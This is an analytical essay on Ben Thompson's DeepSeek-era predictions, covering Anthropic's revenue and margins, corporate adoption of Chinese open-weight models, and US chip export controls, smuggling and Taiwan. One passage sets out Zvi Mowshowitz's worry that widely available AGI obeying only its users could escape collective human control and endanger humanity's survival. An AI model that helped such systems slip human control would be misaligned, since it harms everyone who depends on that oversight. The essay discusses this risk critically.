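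Businesses chose Claude even though cheaper models existed. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 495 American business decision-makers in November 2025 and estimated that Anthropic received 40% of corporate spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which cites the survey, gives Claude Fable 5.1's list price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In January 2025, Anthropic charged $3 and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fable can do much more, so a given task does not necessarily cost more, but customers still pay a premium for a leading model.

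Thompson's forecast about margins is harder to judge. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 at about 44%, far from the collapse he expected, though well below Nvidia's 75%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gave an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter and considered the company profitable. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, without the adjustments, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity.

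The operating loss was only about 3% of revenue. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was far larger, at $104 billion, but $94 billion of it was an accounting charge related to financing agreements, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The operating figures are a better guide to whether selling access to models is a good business.

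Competition still hurts Anthropic when Claude's lead narrows. Mowshowitz put the company's revenue growth at 45% over the three months of the third quarter, a slowdown he linked to unpopular Claude models and an impressive new one from OpenAI. Thompson had described this weakness, though here the pressure came from quality rather than price. Anthropic has also made $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. If cheaper rivals catch up before then, it will still owe the money. Thompson had seen the same danger for Microsoft in paying for a single $100 billion data center.

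He was right about consumers. When Anthropic filed its draft registration to sell shares, Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott praised its base of business users but considered Claude uncompetitive as a consumer platform, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

### How far models became commodities

Thompson expected Microsoft and Amazon to gain by serving cheap models to their cloud customers, and Apple by selling devices that could run models themselves. He expected Meta to gain the most, because cheaper inference would help every part of its business. He thought Google was probably worse off, since efficient models would reduce the advantage of its own AI chips and free AI would compete with its search engine.

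By mid-2025 Thompson had changed some of these views. Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed, and the company was offering researchers hundreds of millions of dollars to help it catch up. He wrote in Stratechery that this suggested AI threatened Meta's core business more than he had realized. He had become more optimistic about Amazon, partly because of its stable partnership with Anthropic. Apple's models were far behind the best, but AI did not immediately threaten its device sales. Google had improved its models quickly and offered the most attractive prices of any leading lab. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The forecasts for Meta and Google have therefore proved the least accurate.

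Models just behind the leading ones did become more of a commodity. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. That gap may not matter to a company sorting customer messages, but a company that wants an agent to work on difficult software for a day may pay a lot for the better model. This helps explain why Anthropic grew so fast while free alternatives kept improving.

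American companies have adopted the Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on this, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs found that both startups and large companies were choosing these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, which Thompson had used as his example of a customer who could leave Anthropic.

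The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. A few prominent adopters don't show how much business the closed labs have lost, and Anthropic's revenue suggests that plenty of customers stayed. But large companies have strong reasons to keep open the option of using Chinese models. Stratechery's index page *DeepSeek* lists a later article in which Thompson argued that Microsoft also had a strong incentive to use them.

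### Thompson's argument for openness

Thompson also used DeepSeek's success to attack how American labs talked about safety. He had argued since 2023 that regulation protects established companies, and found it telling that the early winners in AI raised the loudest alarms while they kept building it. In the FAQ he blamed OpenAI for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. OpenAI had stopped publishing its best models in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to generate deceptive or abusive text. Six years later anyone could download a far better model from China, and Thompson concluded that OpenAI's attempt at control had "utterly failed".

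He thought AI systems were beginning to train one another, and he understood why that worried people. But he saw no way to stop it, and he preferred a world with many AIs to one with "an unaccountable board ruling all of us".

Mowshowitz took the opposite view that same week. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the size of the risk and about which models were safe to publish, but he was alarmed that many who had previously objected to particular restrictions now seemed to reject any limit. His concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If everyone had an AGI that obeyed only its user, he saw no way for people to collectively control what followed. He had heard no argument for how this could end well, and he thought humanity would probably not survive it.

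Thompson's point about motives is weaker than it looks, because a company can profit from a true warning. Mowshowitz, who had no lab to protect, was more alarmed than most executives. He also criticized Anthropic's Amodei for urging America to race ahead of China in an essay that left out safety. Sounding the alarm doesn't always serve a lab's interests, either. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares in 2026, Mowshowitz found that the company had played down the dangers in its filing.

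The GPT-2 example is also less damaging than Thompson suggested. In the statement he quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit who had it at first and to gain time for discussion, and it did gain some time. Thompson has a stronger case against permanent control. Open models are only months behind, so a lab can't keep a capability to itself for long by keeping its weights secret.

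That short delay also supports Mowshowitz's worry. A company can cut off a customer who misuses a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Giving more people access to more AIs is safer only if people can use them to defend themselves about as well as others can use them to attack, and Thompson did not show that this would hold for much stronger systems. Mowshowitz's argument also has a gap, because somebody has to run any collective system of control, and Thompson feared that it would be a few unaccountable people.

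Thompson proposed a narrower rule in February 2025. He wrote that a lab had no real excuse for keeping a model closed if it was no better than DeepSeek's, since anyone worried about misuse already had to deal with DeepSeek's model. Mowshowitz's objection barely applies to this rule, because withholding such a model would protect almost nobody. But the rule doesn't justify publishing a model stronger than any already available, which is the decision that worried Mowshowitz.

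## US export controls and competition with China

What Thompson called the chip ban was a series of rules, and DeepSeek built V3 with chips that the earliest version allowed. The first rules, which the Biden administration issued on 7 October 2022, restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the link to other chips. This ruled out Nvidia's A100, then the best AI chip on the market, and its coming successor, the H100. Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, written in early 2025 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, says that officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on a much weaker chip from 2017. The officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed within one of the limits.

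Nvidia quickly adapted the A100 for China by blowing some of the fuses built into its chips for switching off faulty parts after manufacture. This slowed the chip's link but kept its full processing power, and Nvidia sold the result as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100, needed only minor redesign. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not fix it until October 2023, when new rules covered both chips. Over those twelve months Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China, though some of that was for chips with little use in AI. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which is worse for training but good at inference.

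In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the weights of some AI models. Thompson complained about this permission-based system in the FAQ. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

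### Whether DeepSeek's chips were legal

Thompson answered "Nope" to the question of whether DeepSeek had violated the ban, saying the rules prohibited H100s but not H800s. That was true only until October 2023, so selling an H800 to China had been illegal for 15 months when he wrote. DeepSeek's H800s were still legal purchases if they shipped before the change, which Amodei thought likely.

Estimates of DeepSeek's total chip stock vary widely. The lowest comes from ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the View from China*, which rejects the 50,000-chip figure as "definitely not reality" and says DeepSeek avoided buying banned chips. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* repeats a report of 50,000 H800s. SemiAnalysis gives the most detailed breakdown, citing anonymous industry sources.

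| Estimate | A100 | H800 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, lower | 10,000 | possibly 3,000 | none | none given |
| ChinaTalk, higher | 10,000 | 50,000 | none given | none given |
| SemiAnalysis | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

Part of the disagreement came from a mix-up over chip names. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Thompson guessed that Wang had misread a post by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis about 50,000 "Hopper" chips, a family that includes the H800 and H20 as well as the H100. Amodei made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in a footnote.

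The H100s matter most for legality, because Nvidia was never allowed to sell them to China. If DeepSeek had any there, someone had smuggled them in. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls, while CSIS noted that DeepSeek would have good reason to hide any violation. V3's design is strong evidence that it ran on H800s, since much of its engineering dealt with their slow links, but it doesn't show what other chips DeepSeek had in its data centers.

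Smuggling was certainly possible by then. Chinese companies had little reason to pay smugglers for slightly better chips while the A800 and H800 were legal, but that changed after October 2023. In mid-2024 the news site The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. When some smugglers learned of a coming inspection, they copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which was responsible for catching them, had fewer than 600 employees to cover all restricted technologies in all countries.

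### Whether the controls made DeepSeek efficient

Thompson's view of the policy was mixed. He granted on Stratechery that there was a logical case for the ban because chips, unlike software and know-how, are physical objects that can be embargoed. He thought the United States was justified in keeping them from China, especially as the American lead in software was disappearing. He also admitted that DeepSeek would be more effective with more computing power.

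But he believed that the early controls had led directly to DeepSeek's innovations, and that Chinese companies could apply these to Huawei's Ascend chips as well as to Nvidia's. Over time, he thought, the ban would create competitors in chips and chipmaking equipment, industries that America and its allies dominated. He wanted the United States to compete by inventing new things rather than by restricting China's access to existing technology.

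CSIS objected to Thompson's argument on several grounds. Every leading lab was already trying to save computing power because it costs so much, and DeepSeek's parent company had been obsessed with efficient computing before there were any controls. The argument also leaves out how far China might have got with unlimited chips. And Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so any it sold to China would mostly have gone to American customers otherwise. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

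Thompson's argument that export controls prompted DeepSeek's inventions is convincing for only some of them. The code that managed traffic between chips made sense because the H800's link was slow, and a lab with H100s would probably not have bothered. The mixture of experts and the compressed attention save computation or memory on any chip, so DeepSeek had reason to develop them with or without a ban. Even where the controls did prompt an invention, China gained less than Thompson's argument suggests, because DeepSeek published its methods and American labs could use them on far more chips.

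### Amodei's case for stricter controls

In the essay that Sharp Tech linked for its 30 January episode, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important. In his view, labs put the money they save through efficiency into training better models, so cheaper training doesn't reduce the value of more chips.

Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, both countries would have the technology, and Amodei feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. If China couldn't get them, the United States and its allies would lead at least for a time, and might extend that lead by using AI to build better AI.

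In his view, DeepSeek's tens of thousands of chips did not weaken this argument, because the controls were never meant to stop purchases on that scale. He wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden, but that $10 billion is hard to hide and a million chips are hard to move physically. The smuggling reports are roughly consistent with this. Eight networks selling $100 million each would total $800 million, though there may have been other networks, and some of the eight may have sold much more.

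Amodei also saw the mix of chips DeepSeek reportedly had as a sign that the controls were working, because otherwise the company would have bought only H100s. That is fair, but by the same estimate 30,000 of its 50,000 Hopper chips were H20s, which Nvidia could still sell legally and which Amodei also wanted to ban.

The essay has a larger gap in its treatment of remote access to chips. A Chinese company can train a model without owning chips or bringing them into China by renting computing time in Malaysia or Singapore, and ChinaTalk noted in early 2025 that the controls did not cover DeepSeek's use of foreign cloud providers. Rules about shipping hardware to China could not on their own keep China from getting millions of chips, though Amodei called well-enforced controls the only thing that could.

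### The debate with Bishop and the Taiwan proposal

The Sharp Tech show notes for the 19 February debate between Thompson and Bishop link to a 2018 article Thompson wrote when the US government cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from American suppliers. He predicted that the cutoff would push China to invest more heavily in its own chips.

The hosts also discussed a meeting two days earlier between Xi Jinping and the heads of China's technology companies, including Liang. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that he was less worried about chips after recent breakthroughs, and that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Ren had good reason to sound confident in front of Xi, but the plan was just what Thompson had warned about.

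Thompson turned these concerns into a proposal the following week, in "AI Promise and Chip Precariousness" on Stratechery. He reasoned as follows:

1. A war over Taiwan would destroy TSMC's factories. As long as China needs TSMC's chips, it has a strong reason to leave the island alone.
2. American restrictions have reduced that need. Trump cut off Huawei from TSMC in 2020, and later rules pushed other Chinese companies toward SMIC, the domestic manufacturer.
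3. American AI has meanwhile come to depend on TSMC completely. It makes Nvidia's chips and also the ones that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves.
4. China has been able to wait, because time has favored it militarily and industrially. If America develops AI with military uses while China is cut off, China has a reason to attack sooner.

He therefore wanted to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and to let Huawei manufacture at TSMC again, perhaps as part of a broader agreement with China. The United States would also close the loopholes in its controls on chipmaking equipment, so that SMIC could not catch up. The government would subsidize American factories for the older chips used in cars and appliances and, through Intel, for the most advanced ones. Thompson warned readers that he found some of these ideas distasteful or even dangerous.

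The last step in Thompson's reasoning is a serious problem for Amodei, because Thompson thought China might attack in the world Amodei hoped for, where only America and its allies have the most powerful AI. Amodei did not discuss Taiwan in the essay. Thompson admitted that his own plan would "unleash China in terms of AI", and said little about what the Chinese military would do with it.

The weakest part of the argument is the idea that trade would make China dependent again. China wanted to replace foreign technology even before the ban. According to CSIS, the Communist Party had already ordered government agencies to do so within three years when Huawei was preparing its own AI chip for 2020. Having lost access to TSMC once, Chinese leaders would expect to lose it again whenever relations soured. They could buy from TSMC while they had access and keep funding SMIC. They may also care about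 Taiwan more for political reasons than for its chips, in which case even real dependence might not deter them.

Huawei's behavior does support one of Thompson's predictions, that the company would choose TSMC if it could, whatever Ren told Xi. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had already made more than 2 million dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) for shell companies acting for Huawei. Huawei's best AI chip of the time, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so this was enough for a million chips before losses in assembly.

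Letting Huawei back into TSMC still carries more risk than selling Nvidia's chips to China. Before 2020, Huawei had been ready to challenge Nvidia in China, with TSMC making its chips and the government pressing customers to buy Chinese. Thompson hoped that access to Nvidia's best chips would keep Chinese companies using Nvidia's software, but Huawei chips made with TSMC's best process would give those companies a much better alternative than they had. The United States could get some of the dependence Thompson wanted by selling Nvidia's chips, which TSMC also makes, without strengthening Nvidia's rival.

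Thompson's case for stricter equipment controls is much stronger, and CSIS supplies good evidence for it. SMIC had plenty of lithography machines but was short of American tools for other steps, such as etching and inspection. Other Chinese firms bought such tools legally by promising to make only older kinds of chips, then sold them to SMIC. Sharp Tech's 27 February episode linked to a SemiAnalysis article on similar evasion. Thompson himself raised the main objection, that China would try harder to build its own equipment. Huawei was already investing about $1.66 billion in a Shanghai research site to do this. ICLE, a law and economics research center, notes that other observers also doubt the chip controls but favor tighter ones on equipment.

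American chip factories would protect the economy if Taiwan's were lost, but Thompson accepted that they would take a long time to build. He agreed with Trump that Taiwan uses TSMC as leverage to make sure America defends it, and American factories might weaken that leverage because America would have less to lose. When TSMC announced more American plants in March 2025 without saying when they would open or what processes they would use, Thompson concluded on Stratechery that Taiwan was keeping its "Silicon Shield".

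Rangoola, in *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs*, called the article compelling but noted that it went against the consensus in Washington. Thompson sensibly conceded days later that ending the ban might be a mistake. The plan would give up a definite advantage in computing power in return for an effect on Chinese decisions that nobody can measure.

### What happened to the rules

The Trump administration tried parts of both approaches. In April 2025 it restricted exports of the H20 to China, as Amodei had wanted. Thompson wrote that Nvidia would apparently never be allowed to sell AI chips to China again, while Huawei was building its own supercomputer, the CloudMatrix 384, with outside help. The administration reversed the restriction in July.

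The Commerce Department went further in January 2026, when it began reviewing license applications for the much stronger H200 chip case by case instead of normally refusing them. Sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce supply for American customers, which addressed CSIS's point about scarce chips. The Information later reported, in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that the head of the department's export-control bureau had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

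On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the normally confidential licensing records. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and received approval for over 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies.

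The records, dated 11 May, list all these chips as approved but not shipped, and Nvidia has said that it stopped shipping H200s to China. This only partly tested Thompson's idea, since the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip and Huawei was still shut out of TSMC. But it does show that allowing sales won't make China dependent on Taiwan unless the chips arrive and customers expect more to follow.

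In early 2025 CSIS put SMIC's yield for Huawei's Ascend dies at about 20%, or 16 fully working dies out of the 80 on each wafer. SMIC planned to process 50,000 wafers a month at this level of technology by the end of the year. If it used them all for Ascend dies, and three-quarters of the chips survived assembly, Huawei would get 300,000 of its two-die 910C chips a month. The real number was bound to be far lower, because SMIC had to make phone chips and many other products with the same equipment. Still, a quarter of the capacity would give Huawei 900,000 a year, about as many as the H200-class chips that Washington approved in six months.

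Huawei's AI chips had shortcomings in performance and software as well as quantity. DeepSeek tested the Ascend 910C and reportedly found it delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in inference but was unattractive for training. DeepSeek also expected Huawei's software to need years of work. It was adapting its models to run on Ascend chips, which could relieve a shortage of computing power for serving users while leaving it dependent on Nvidia for training.

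The government finally addressed rented chips with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 770 H800s at the peak speed Thompson cited. The cluster that trained V3 would have had more than two and a half times the threshold amount.

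The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. Amodei's strategy was much harder to carry out without such a rule, but the rule came almost two years after DeepSeek's breakthrough.

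### The smuggling inquiry

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that, according to Huang, the diversion happens after Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers, who build them into systems for data centers and cloud companies. Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

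Senators asked in particular about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. House Democrats are separately seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Huang's admission confirms that chips are being smuggled, as The Information had reported in 2024, but doesn't establish how many. Amodei's argument depends on that number. A few tens of thousands would fit his expectation that small leaks are unavoidable, while several hundred thousand would mean he had overestimated how hard chips are to hide. Nvidia has developed software, Fleet Intelligence, that helps verify where its chips are, though Huang conceded that some customers and countries may refuse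 it.

Huang still argued for selling older generations of chips to China if the government allows it, a more modest version of Thompson's proposal. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that "totally unacceptable". Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, wanted the door to China "slammed shut", and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, was just as hostile to the sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department approved the H200 licenses, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
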